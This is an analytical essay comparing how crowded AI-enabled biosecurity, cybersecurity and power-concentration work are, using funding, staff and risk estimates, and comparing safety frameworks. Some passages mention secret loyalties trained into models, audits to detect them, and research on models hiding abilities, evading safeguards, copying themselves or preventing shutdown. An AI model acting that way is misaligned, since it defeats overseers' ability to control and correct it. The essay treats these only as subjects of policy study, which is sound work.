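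The 5 per cent is a guess, and it resembles Lewis's quality adjustment more than a narrow count. Clare noted that only a small number of these people probably focus on preventing the worst outcomes, such as extinction, but he didn't reduce his total to reflect this. He also gave no figure for philanthropic spending on war. At $100,000 a worker, 13,000 people are equivalent to $1.3 billion a year, which is within the $1 billion to $2 billion that 80,000 Hours gives for engineered pandemics. If including other countries triples the number of workers, war is two to four times as crowded as engineered pandemics.

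80,000 Hours calls great-power war "a lot less neglected" than some of its other top problems, and says this is the most obvious reason not to work on it. Clare compared his figure of 13,000 people with an earlier estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI, a difference of three points. He also thought reducing the chance of war was at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount.

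War kept its place because of its importance. Clare put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance that war would directly do serious damage to humanity's long-term future this century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. A statistical model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to past wars implied that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5 per cent over 50 wars. Clare thought this too high, because an extinction-level war would have to be over 100 times larger than the Second World War. Adding up rough guesses for particular weapons gave him only 0.025 per cent. He settled on a range of 0.025 to 1 per cent for extinction, then doubled it to include lasting political changes. The top of the final range is 40 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about importance is larger than the difference in crowding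 between war and AI.

Clare's later estimate for stable totalitarianism, 0.3 per cent, falls inside his range for war. He knew of nobody who worked entirely on totalitarianism, compared with 13,000 people on war. Even if we assume one person worked on totalitarianism, the ITN formula would favour it by more than eight points if the two problems were equally important and tractable. Yet 80,000 Hours rated totalitarianism only "sometimes recommended". Part of the explanation may be that tension between great powers also makes other dangers worse, for example by encouraging countries to race to build AI or biological weapons. Clare also suggested five areas of useful work on war, from crisis hotlines to the control of nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours ranked war higher even though many political scientists study it, so the existence of political scientists cannot by itself explain totalitarianism's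 lower ranking.

Clare used the data and theories of international relations scholars and saw the scholars as possible colleagues, but pointed out that they disagree about basic questions such as when deterrence works. He thought the field needed people to implement policies more than it needed research, and that experts who understood both geopolitics and AI were in very short supply. He was recommending a neglected speciality within a crowded field, much as Founders Pledge does with climate change.

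80,000 Hours allows narrow counts in its advice on climate change and war, but the figures it uses to compare whole problems are less consistent. Engineered pandemics and power concentration get narrow counts, the count for war is cut by 95 per cent, and climate change usually gets its full total. These differences match 80,000 Hours' ranking of the problems more closely than any division between technical and political fields. The reasoning could therefore be circular, because a problem that 80,000 Hours already considers important may get the count that makes it look most neglected. Publishing an estimate of spending on extreme climate risks beside the one for engineered pandemics would let readers check for this.

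## The three fields measured by the same count

The published figures allow only a partial like-for-like comparison of the three fields. Nobody seems to have applied Lewis's quality adjustment outside biosecurity, and 80,000 Hours gives no figure for the established field's work on political power.

80,000 Hours treats security much as it treats political power. Its 2026 career review, *AI security*, describes security as "a crowded market" in which very few firms work on controlling AI or on defending systems against states. The review calls AI security "a small field" and does not focus on conventional security work done with AI tools.

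The best source on security staffing is *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, in which Chaver counts 40 to 60 full-time equivalents protecting AI systems. Many more people work on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, the subject of the original complaint. Her counts for evaluating hacking abilities, tracking real attacks, and securing critical infrastructure and AI-written code add up to 345 to 440 people, though some may be counted twice and many work on these problems only part time.

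| Field | What the count includes | Figure | Year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | All spending on disease outbreaks | $130 billion | 2024 | Broad, no discount |
| Pandemics | Work on catastrophic biological risks | $1 billion | 2020 | Quality-adjusted |
| Pandemics | People working on engineered pathogens | Fewer than 200 | 2026 | Narrow, full time only |
| Security | All customer spending | $193 billion | 2024 | Broad, no discount, no in-house salaries |
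| Security | Products for securing AI systems | $3 billion | 2026 | Narrower, no discount |
| Security | People protecting AI systems | 40–60 | 2025–26 | Narrow, full-time equivalents |
| Security | People working on AI-enabled attacks | 345–440 | 2025–26 | Narrow, includes part-time work |
| Political power | NATO military spending | $1.2 trillion | 2023 | Broad, no discount |
| Political power | Think tanks defending democracy | $10–100 million | 2024 | No discount, no government money |
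| Political power | People working on AI-enabled power concentration | A few dozen | 2025 | Narrow, includes part-time work |

### The value of the next dollar

If two problems are equally important and equally tractable, the formula for marginal value reduces to a ratio of resources. A dollar spent on political power is worth more than a dollar spent on pandemics by a factor of

pandemic spending / political spending

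With Lewis's $1 billion and Clare's range for think tanks, this gives

$1 billion / $100 million = 10

$1 billion / $10 million = 100

A dollar spent defending democracy would do 10 to 100 times as much good, which is a lead of two to four points on the 80,000 Hours scale. The broadest counts reverse the order:

$130 billion / $1,200 billion ≈ 0.11

Now a dollar spent on political power does about a ninth as much good as one spent on pandemics. A dollar spent on cybersecurity would do two-thirds as much good as one spent on pandemics and six times as much as one spent on political power. The choice between the two pairs of figures could change the answer by a factor of more than 900, or almost six points.

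Neither pair is well matched. Lewis began with government budgets and discounted them, whereas Clare's figure for think tanks leaves out governments and has no discount. Discounting Clare's figure would make political power look even more neglected. If a tenth of the think tanks' work bears on permanent dictatorship, useful spending is only $1 million to $10 million, and the advantage over pandemics grows to a factor of between 100 and 1,000. The discounted figure is the right one for a donor who can pick the relevant projects, because it gives the value of a dollar spent on those projects, while the undiscounted figure gives the value of a dollar spread across the field in the usual way.

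Adding government money has the opposite effect. Lewis's $1 billion equals 1/1,200 of NATO's military spending. If more than that share helped prevent permanent dictatorship, the political problem would have more useful money behind it than the biological one. The $1 billion is also about 1/130 of world spending on disease outbreaks, though the two estimates are four years apart. Discounting NATO's spending by the same factor would leave about $9 billion, making political power nine times as crowded as pandemics. Which field is more crowded therefore depends on whether military spending should be discounted at least nine times as heavily as health spending.

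It probably does, at least for AI-enabled coups. NATO's armies might stop a foreign conqueror, which was part of what Clare had in mind, but they offer much less protection against a head of state who commands one of them. Some of the money may pay for autonomous weapons that replace soldiers who would have refused an illegal order. A better broad count would cover courts, legislatures, election authorities and the press. It would probably come to many billions of dollars, so political power might still be about as crowded as pandemics.

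Philanthropic money is easier to compare. Coefficient Giving has given more than $260 million to biosecurity, with a focus on catastrophic risks. That is 65 times the $4 million in the only public grant round for AI-enabled power concentration that 80,000 Hours knew of in September 2025. The ratio compares one funder's total over a decade with a single programme, and it leaves out private grants on the political side. Longview's 2026 grants will also reduce it. Still, the ratio doesn't depend on guessing how useful an army is, and it falls within the range of 10 to 100 from the estimates by Lewis and Clare.

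### The value of the next person

If "a few dozen" means 36, power concentration has nearly as many people as Chaver's 40 to 60 protecting AI systems. But she was counting full-time equivalents, and the few dozen are individuals, most of whom may work on the problem part time. She estimated that about 120 people supplied the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time workers, or roughly 0.42 each. At the same rate, the 36 people working on power concentration come to

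36 × 50 / 120 = 15 full-time equivalents

Protecting AI systems then has about three times as many workers as power concentration. Between 145 and 185 full-time equivalents work on AI-enabled attacks, close to the figure of fewer than 200 for engineered pathogens. An extra person would therefore do roughly ten times as much good working on power concentration as on either AI-enabled attacks or engineered pathogens, again assuming equal importance and tractability.

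That is a gap of about two points, half of what 80,000 Hours wants before it is reasonably confident in a ranking. The gap also depends on where people draw the boundaries between fields. The 80,000 Hours review of AI security includes attackers who insert secret loyalties into a model before trying to seize power, so someone who looks for such loyalties could be counted under either security or political power. Moving ten full-time workers from the security total to the political one would shrink the difference between those totals from threefold to 1.6-fold.

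The staff counts favour political power less strongly than the think-tank budgets do, but they are easier to compare with one another because they all exclude most of the established field and date from 2025 or 2026. On this evidence, AI safety took up biosecurity and cybersecurity when both were more crowded than power concentration, even by narrow counts. That would be consistent if those two problems were about ten times as important or as easy to make progress on.

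### Stated probabilities

Importance depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Probability estimates have been published for pandemics and stable totalitarianism, but there is no comparable figure for security. The 80,000 Hours review traces most of the worst outcomes from AI to security failures, including a virus designed with a jailbroken model. Part of security's importance therefore comes from the other two fields, so adding the three together would count some of the danger twice.

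Clare put the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly a century at 0.3 per cent. The forecasting tournament's median estimates for human extinction through a biological catastrophe ranged from 0.002 to 1 per cent. Clare's figure is about 150 times the lowest median and a third of the highest. Anyone who ranks pandemics above stable totalitarianism purely because they think extinction by disease is more likely must be relying on estimates near the top of that range.

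But a number can easily fall inside a range whose ends differ by a factor of 500. Clare's earlier estimate, 1 in 33,000, was also inside it, although it was a hundred times lower than his revised estimate of 0.3 per cent. The ends of the range come from groups of people who disagreed, while Clare alone produced the 0.3 per cent, by multiplying three guesses. If the tournament had asked its participants about permanent dictatorship, their answers might have varied just as much.

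The outcomes also differ. 80,000 Hours calls life under a stable totalitarian regime "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction". However, one route it describes is a regime entrenching itself in a single large country, which would leave most of humanity outside its control. If such a regime were counted as a fifth as bad as extinction, the importance of that route would fall by a factor of five. Partial control is also more likely than control of the whole world. *David Althaus's Shortform* puts the chance that a totalitarian regime would control a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future considerably higher than 1 in 30,000. The higher probability at least partly offsets the smaller harm.

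Both figures leave out lesser disasters. The tournament's medians for a biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity were 1 to 3 per cent, three to ten times Clare's 0.3 per cent. His estimate excludes dictatorships that last only decades, yet 80,000 Hours notes that twentieth-century totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, perhaps more than 100 million. Someone who cares about disasters of this size would have to include them for both biosecurity and political power. The tournament's estimates were 4 to 10 per cent for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people) by 2100, but Clare gave no comparable figure for shorter dictatorships.

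### How large a tractability gap would be needed

With the counts and probabilities side by side, the formula gives the difference in tractability that would make the two problems equally good uses of another dollar or another person. If the outcomes are equally bad, that difference is

(probability of dictatorship / probability of extinction) × (biological resources / political resources)

The pandemics profile from 80,000 Hours cites researchers who put the chance of extinction over the next 100 years above 1 in 10,000 and possibly as high as 1 in 100. Clare's estimate covers about the same period. Each figure below is how many times more tractable pandemics would have to be for the two problems to tie.

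| Resources compared | If the extinction risk is 1 in 10,000 | If the extinction risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion and $10 million | 3,100 | 31 |
| $1 billion and $100 million | 310 | 3.1 |
| 200 and 15 full-time equivalents | 420 | 4.2 |
| $130 billion and $1.2 trillion | 3.4 | 0.03 |

The staff row is based on the assumption that Clare's probability also applies to AI-enabled power concentration, for which 80,000 Hours has published no overall figure. In the bottom right cell the gap is reversed, and work against dictatorship would have to be about 30 times more tractable than work on pandemics to match it.

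Some of these gaps are more plausible than they look. Suppose that doubling biological spending, from $1 billion to $2 billion, removed a tenth of the extinction risk. With a gap of 31, the problems would tie if doubling think-tank spending, from $10 million to $20 million, removed 0.3 per cent of the risk of permanent dictatorship. It might well remove less, since 80,000 Hours thought that almost none of these institutions were considering the AI scenarios that worried it most. With a gap of 3,100, doubling think-tank spending would have to remove only 0.003 per cent of the risk, and only someone very pessimistic about politics would expect it to remove less than that.

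The nearest thing to a published estimate of the gap is Clare's judgment that the risk of great-power war is at least ten times harder to reduce than the risk of a biotechnology catastrophe. If preventing dictatorship is also ten times harder, four of the eight cells favour work on pandemics: both cells that use the broadest counts, and two of the other three in the column where the extinction risk is 1 in 100. If dictatorship is also treated as a fifth as bad as extinction, the cell with a gap of 31 favours pandemics too. The three cells that combine a low extinction risk with narrower counts would still favour work against dictatorship by a wide margin.

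The low ranking of stable totalitarianism in 2024 is easy to defend for someone who accepts the highest estimates of biological risk and thinks politics is moderately harder to influence. Someone who accepts the low estimates has to either think politics is hundreds of times harder to influence or use a broad count that includes armies. 80,000 Hours never published the combination of figures behind its ranking. Readers can work out how much tractability would have had to contribute, but not whether it contributed that much or the ranking rested on an unwritten judgment.

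The current ranking, which puts power concentration above engineered pandemics, is much easier to explain. Given the staff counts and Clare's probability, it holds even at an extinction risk of 1 in 100, as long as pandemics are no more than about four times as tractable as power concentration. With Clare's tractability factor of ten, it would hold only if the extinction risk were below about 1 in 240.

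## Reasons other than crowding for treating the fields differently

If the three problems were equally important and tractable, an extra person would do about ten times as much good working on power concentration as on engineered pathogens or AI-enabled attacks. People in AI safety may still have had good reasons to take up the other two first. But such a reason justifies treating the fields differently only if it still favours biosecurity and cybersecurity when applied to all three by the same standard.

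### Whether the established field will act without help

The formula for marginal value uses R, the resources a problem has today, but a newcomer's work may take years to matter. If F other workers will join in the meantime without prompting, the value of the newcomer's work depends on R + F instead. This reason still concerns neglectedness, but applying it requires forecasting F as well as counting R.

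Roughly 165 full-time equivalents work on AI-enabled attacks and 15 on power concentration, a ratio of 11. Suppose that worsening attacks lead companies to expand the first group to 1,650, while the second only doubles to 30. The ratio would then be 55, making the case for choosing power concentration five times as strong as it is on today's counts. These growth rates are invented, so they can't show that this will happen, but software companies do have strong commercial reasons to expand this work. Chaver relied on a similar forecast when she recommended work on rogue AI over general cyber defence.

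Biosecurity is a mixed case. Established organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative have started working on AI, and AI companies test their models for dangerous biological knowledge. But nobody earns much by stockpiling respirators for a pandemic that may never come, and many governments still haven't stockpiled them.

In politics the gap is wider. Courts and election authorities don't usually employ people who can inspect an AI model for hidden loyalties, and they have no product whose sales would pay for the work. Political scientists have good career reasons to write about AI, so scholarship will probably grow without help from AI safety, but it probably won't lead to audits of models. Applying this reason evenly would put AI-enabled attacks last of the three, and it wouldn't support leaving power concentration to others.

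### Governments as defenders and as suspects

A researcher who finds a weakness in pandemic preparedness can take it to a health ministry, which has money, staff and legal powers, and wants to fix the problem. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments hold AI developers to account for catastrophic risks and invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. But someone who finds a way for a head of state to take over an army's robots might have to report it to officials who answer to that head of state.

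This reason mainly concerns tractability. It also affects neglectedness, because money that a plotter could use in a coup shouldn't count as effort against coups.

However, governments can also be a source of the threat in biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Soviet anthrax leak of 1979 came from a military laboratory, and states are among the most capable hackers. Intelligence agencies that help to defend networks also look for flaws to exploit, and their tools can leak. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread with the help of an attack tool leaked from the NSA.

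A donor worried about foreign weapons or hackers can usually work with the government at home, whereas a coup would come from inside that government or from a company it depends on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risks from AI depends heavily on the people who build and govern it. His examples include safeguards that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An AI company's leaders have good reason to want those safeguards to work, but leaders planning a coup would be deciding whether to restrain themselves.

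A government is also made up of people who can check one another. 80,000 Hours suggests giving several trusted parties, such as Congress and outside auditors, access to the most capable AI when wider release would be unsafe. It also suggests contracts between AI companies and governments that keep either side from getting too much influence, and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. But it warns that closer government oversight of companies could prevent a coup by executives while making one by officials easier. Anyone campaigning for such a measure has to work out who would gain from it, which makes the task harder than campaigning for a larger vaccine budget.

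These reasons can justify a lower score for tractability and a slower start, but not leaving power concentration to existing institutions, because the argument is that some of those institutions may be the danger. Someone who distrusts governments for this reason can't also count government budgets as evidence that the problem is being handled well.

### Whether anyone can test a model for the danger

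AI companies can do most about dangers they can measure in their own models, because measurement lets them tell whether their safeguards are working. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five conditions for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability affects tractability, but none of the five conditions concerns how many people already work on the problem.

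Cyberattack capabilities are especially suited to testing, because an evaluator can put a model in a closed network and see whether it breaks in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released. Within days, the company concluded from the results and expert opinion that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Nobody could run an equivalent test of whether AI will make voters economically irrelevant.

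The risks that companies and legislators have listed are consistent with this preference for things they can measure. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers a somewhat different set. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two entries for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI, and one for AI that automates research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar list. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines.

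| Document | Risks it lists | Seizure of power by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | No separate entry, but automated research includes disruption of the global balance of power |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Not a tracked category |
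| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cybersecurity, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Not one of its key categories |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical to nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | No separate entry |
| California, SB 53 | Help with chemical to nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI, AI that evades control | No |
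| Anthropic, constitution for Claude | Absolute prohibitions, including help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks | Yes |

SB 53 also requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A bloodless coup would meet neither condition, no matter how long the new regime lasted.

Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whether by military or economic means. This prohibition is listed with the one on weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. At least one leading company therefore treats the political danger as comparable with the biological one when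 it instructs its model, though not when it chooses what to measure. We would expect this difference if measurability were the obstacle, because a company can forbid something without being able to measure it.

If a company's policy has no entry for a risk, that is weak evidence that the company thinks the risk is unimportant. Anthropic's scaling policy has no separate entry for cyberattacks either, but that is little reason to think Anthropic leaves them to the security industry.

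Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also warns that fast research by AI under human control could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations. This includes research on energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. But for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds this "more tractable to assess" than the others. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at AI that could fit two years of past AI progress into one. Under the July version, Anthropic considers whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has helped to double the pace of progress. Both versions measure the speed of research but not who controls the results.

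Once a developer reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop malicious insiders, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff, or for training that departs from the constitution. These measures would make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty. However, Anthropic recommends these controls for the whole industry, and does not promise to adopt them if competitors don't.

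So a lack of testability can't justify excluding the whole political problem. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a coup in hundreds of disguised ways and count the refusals, much as evaluators already do with questions about viruses. 80,000 Hours says auditors could search for a secret loyalty by observing a model in many situations, examining its internal workings, or searching its training data. Under OpenAI's conditions, an AI-enabled coup is arguably severe, new and irremediable, and parts of it are measurable. The parts that no test of a model can capture are slower ones, such as a company growing rich enough to ignore the state.

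Measurements of biological risk are imperfect too, since a high score on written virology questions doesn't show that a model can help a novice in a laboratory. Evaluators still test biological knowledge because an imperfect measurement is useful, and testing whether models refuse to help with a coup could be useful for the same reason.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, which has an obvious political use, along with cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous models. Persuasion was no longer a tracked category in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI was adding research on whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. All of these concern AI escaping human control. Harmful manipulation then appeared in the framework OpenAI wrote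 for regulators, and it is one of the risks developers must assess under the EU's code of practice. The categories can evidently change even when no one has found that a danger is impossible to measure.

Outside testing would be harder to arrange for a secret loyalty than for most other dangers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, though they expected later reviews to have different terms. Such a veto would be much more worrying if reviewers were investigating whether executives had tampered with a model, because the suspects would control what the public learned.

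In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That category presumably includes a loyalty that an employee secretly trains into a model. Anthropic gives the claim less than a page in a chapter of about 60 pages, most of which covers unintended misalignment. The methods for investigating deliberate and unintended misalignment overlap, so the difference in attention is hard to explain only by how easily each can be tested.

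### Whether the work could give people ideas

Research on how someone might seize power could help a person who wants to do it. 80,000 Hours thinks publicity could also give power-seekers ideas, provoke opposition from those who stand to gain, or start a scramble in which people try to seize power because they expect others to. If these risks make extra work harmful on average, the slope p′(R) in the formula is negative, and the field's neglectedness is no reason to enter it.

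Even a small chance of backfiring can matter. Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of reducing the risk by one unit and a 10 per cent chance of increasing it by five:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

The project is worth doing if the chance of backfiring is low enough. At 20 per cent, the expected result is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the world is better off without it. Nobody has good estimates of the chance that research on coups will backfire, so reasonable people can disagree about whether to publish it.

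Biosecurity has the same problem, and in one well-known case warnings backfired. In a 1999 memo that journalists later found on an al-Qaeda computer, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy these weapons were to make. Technical details can be dangerous too. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold parts of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. The board reversed its advice the next year after reviewing revised versions.

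Someone who discovers a cybersecurity flaw usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes after a repair is ready, which reduces the risk of publishing it. Biology has no equally fast repair, since developing a vaccine against a newly published virus could take months or years. Political reforms can take longer still, especially if the person who would lose power has to approve them.

The fields also differ in which kind of information is dangerous. A terrorist who has the idea of a biological attack still needs technical knowledge, so withholding the method may be enough to prevent the attack. A head of state already has an army and advisers, and might need only the idea of asking for robots that are loyal to him or her personally. But books on how to carry out a coup have been on sale for decades, and ambitious politicians already know that loyal soldiers are useful. New ideas therefore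 seem most dangerous when they are specific ways of tampering with AI. Few people could use these, but those few might well read about them.

People in biosecurity responded by choosing their projects carefully. Masks and air filters hardly help an attacker, whereas a list of the easiest viruses to make would help a great deal. 80,000 Hours recommends the same approach to power concentration, favouring audits and transparency over detailed descriptions of how a coup might work. It also suggests using less adversarial language, and advises people to work on something else if they lack good judgement on such matters and have no one to turn to who has it.

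A more difficult trade-off arises between the fields, since spreading access to AI can make a coup harder but a biological attack easier. A funder that worries about only one of these effects is treating the fields inconsistently. Audits avoid most of the trade-off because they can reveal tampering without giving anyone else a copy of the model.

The risk of backfiring is still a reason for caution in all three fields, and a reason to keep some people out of work on political power. It would justify avoiding work on power concentration altogether only if even the safest projects did more harm than good, which seems unlikely for audits.

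### How severe experts think the risks are

Severity is part of a risk's importance, and the best direct comparison of severity comes from a survey of people who study AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

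Experts gave estimates only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or global democratic collapse. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

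| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.1–27.5% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who put it in their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Experts chose these two risks as top concerns most often, in a question that all of them answered about all 24 risks. The difference between 21 and 18 per cent is only about 0.1 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, and the intervals overlap almost completely. If these experts are right, severity is not a reason for people in AI safety to prioritise weapons and cyberattacks over power.

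But the survey's categories fit the three fields poorly. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category includes biological weapons, malicious software and autonomous weapons, so the survey can't show how experts would compare a pandemic with a coup. The "power centralisation" category includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, which are much more likely than a coup. An expert could have rated this category highly because of rich technology companies, without expecting anyone to seize a state.

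The definition of catastrophe may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their scale puts both death tolls in the top category, so it can't record how much worse one is than the other. A five-year horizon also excludes most of the harm from a regime that would last for centuries.

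The percentages are probably too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20 per cent completed the survey. Forecasters in tournaments have given estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for catastrophes by 2030, though they used a much stricter threshold of around 800 million deaths. If experts generally exaggerated, both risks would be affected and their order might not change. But the groups that rated the two risks were partly different, and each may have been especially worried about its own subject.

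The survey also provides some evidence about tractability. When the experts assumed pragmatic measures would be taken, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by 43 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and by 39 per cent for power centralisation. This gap is far smaller than the tenfold difference that could justify ranking the political problem lower. The evidence is weak, because the researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and the experts may have imagined different ones. Some experts thought power centralisation would be especially hard to address, since the companies that develop AI are well placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues concluded that such problems call for competition policy and labour protections, which safety teams at AI companies can't provide.

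A survey from late 2025 can't explain decisions funders made years earlier, but it does make it harder to defend treating the fields very differently today on the grounds that experts consider the political danger minor.

### The case for selective use

A critic's strongest argument would be that people drew the boundaries of these problems inconsistently. People who took up AI-assisted bioweapons didn't have to count the world's health ministries as already working on their problem, because the term "AI-assisted" separated a small new problem from a large old one. The term "AI-enabled" did the same for cyberattacks, and it could have done so equally well for coups. But 80,000 Hours had no separate entry for AI-enabled power grabs until 2025, even though Open Philanthropy's staff had discussed the political misuse of AI since 2015. Before 2025, one of the closest entries was for safeguarding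 liberal democracy, which 80,000 Hours called less neglected.

The new problem appeared near the top of the list two months after Forethought's report on coups, and the field of political science had not shrunk in that time. The critic would say that people in AI safety could have drawn the narrow boundary at any time in the previous decade, and did so only when someone described the problem in terms they liked, such as detecting hidden loyalties and auditing models.

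The critic could add that people found reasons after making their choices. Open Philanthropy cited neglectedness when it entered biosecurity, then stopped requiring it after its own grants had made the field more crowded. When crowding counted against a favoured field, people could always cite something else, such as leverage, severity or a new danger that someone could test for. Each of these may be a good reason, but a person with enough of them to choose from can defend almost any decision, and a rule that never stops people from doing what they already wanted isn't guiding their decisions.

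This argument explains the timing well, but other evidence fits it badly. Hilton and Clare both judged stable totalitarianism highly neglected before 2025, so 80,000 Hours had already used a narrow count for one political problem. AI also advanced quickly in those years, which made coups without human soldiers easier to take seriously. Open Philanthropy's growing emphasis on importance applied to all its causes, so the shift may have been an honest change of mind.

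Dated private records could settle much of this. The most damaging evidence would be two memos by the same grantmaker from the same year, one dismissing general health spending as irrelevant to engineered pandemics and the other rejecting a project on AI and coups because political scientists already study coups. Drafts could show that someone tried several counts and kept the one that supported a ranking already agreed. Rejection letters would show whether funders cited crowding more often in politics than in biology. The records could also clear a funder, for instance if they contained a narrow count for power concentration and a low estimate of tractability, both made before the decision.

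An experiment could test for the habit in people who left no such records. Researchers could give grantmakers descriptions of a problem with identical figures for spending, staff and relevance to the worst case, but randomly label the field as biology, computer security or political science. If the grantmakers called the field crowded more often under the political label, they would be applying the standard selectively, whether or not they knew it.

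Selective use of neglectedness would produce errors that mostly favoured the same fields and persisted after someone pointed them out. People who were honestly inconsistent because they had never compared their methods would sometimes favour problems they liked and sometimes problems they disliked, and they would correct their errors when told. The uneven counts at 80,000 Hours sometimes favoured the political problem, and its comparisons between climate change and pandemics vary widely, which looks more careless than deliberate.

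A group can also look inconsistent when every member is consistent. Imagine three funders who vote on whether to support work on AI-assisted bioweapons and on AI-enabled coups. Ana uses broad counts for both and rejects both as crowded. Ben uses narrow counts and supports both. Carla also uses narrow counts, but she thinks politics is too hard to influence, so she supports only the work on bioweapons. The group therefore funds the work on bioweapons and rejects the work on coups, each by two votes to one. An outsider who heard only Ana's reason for rejecting the work on coups, and then saw the grants for work on bioweapons, would wrongly conclude that the funders had applied neglectedness selectively.

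Many people in AI safety trained in technical subjects, and may have chosen problems they already knew how to work on. Others may have avoided working on the concentration of political power because they feared the work would look like opposition to a particular party or politician.
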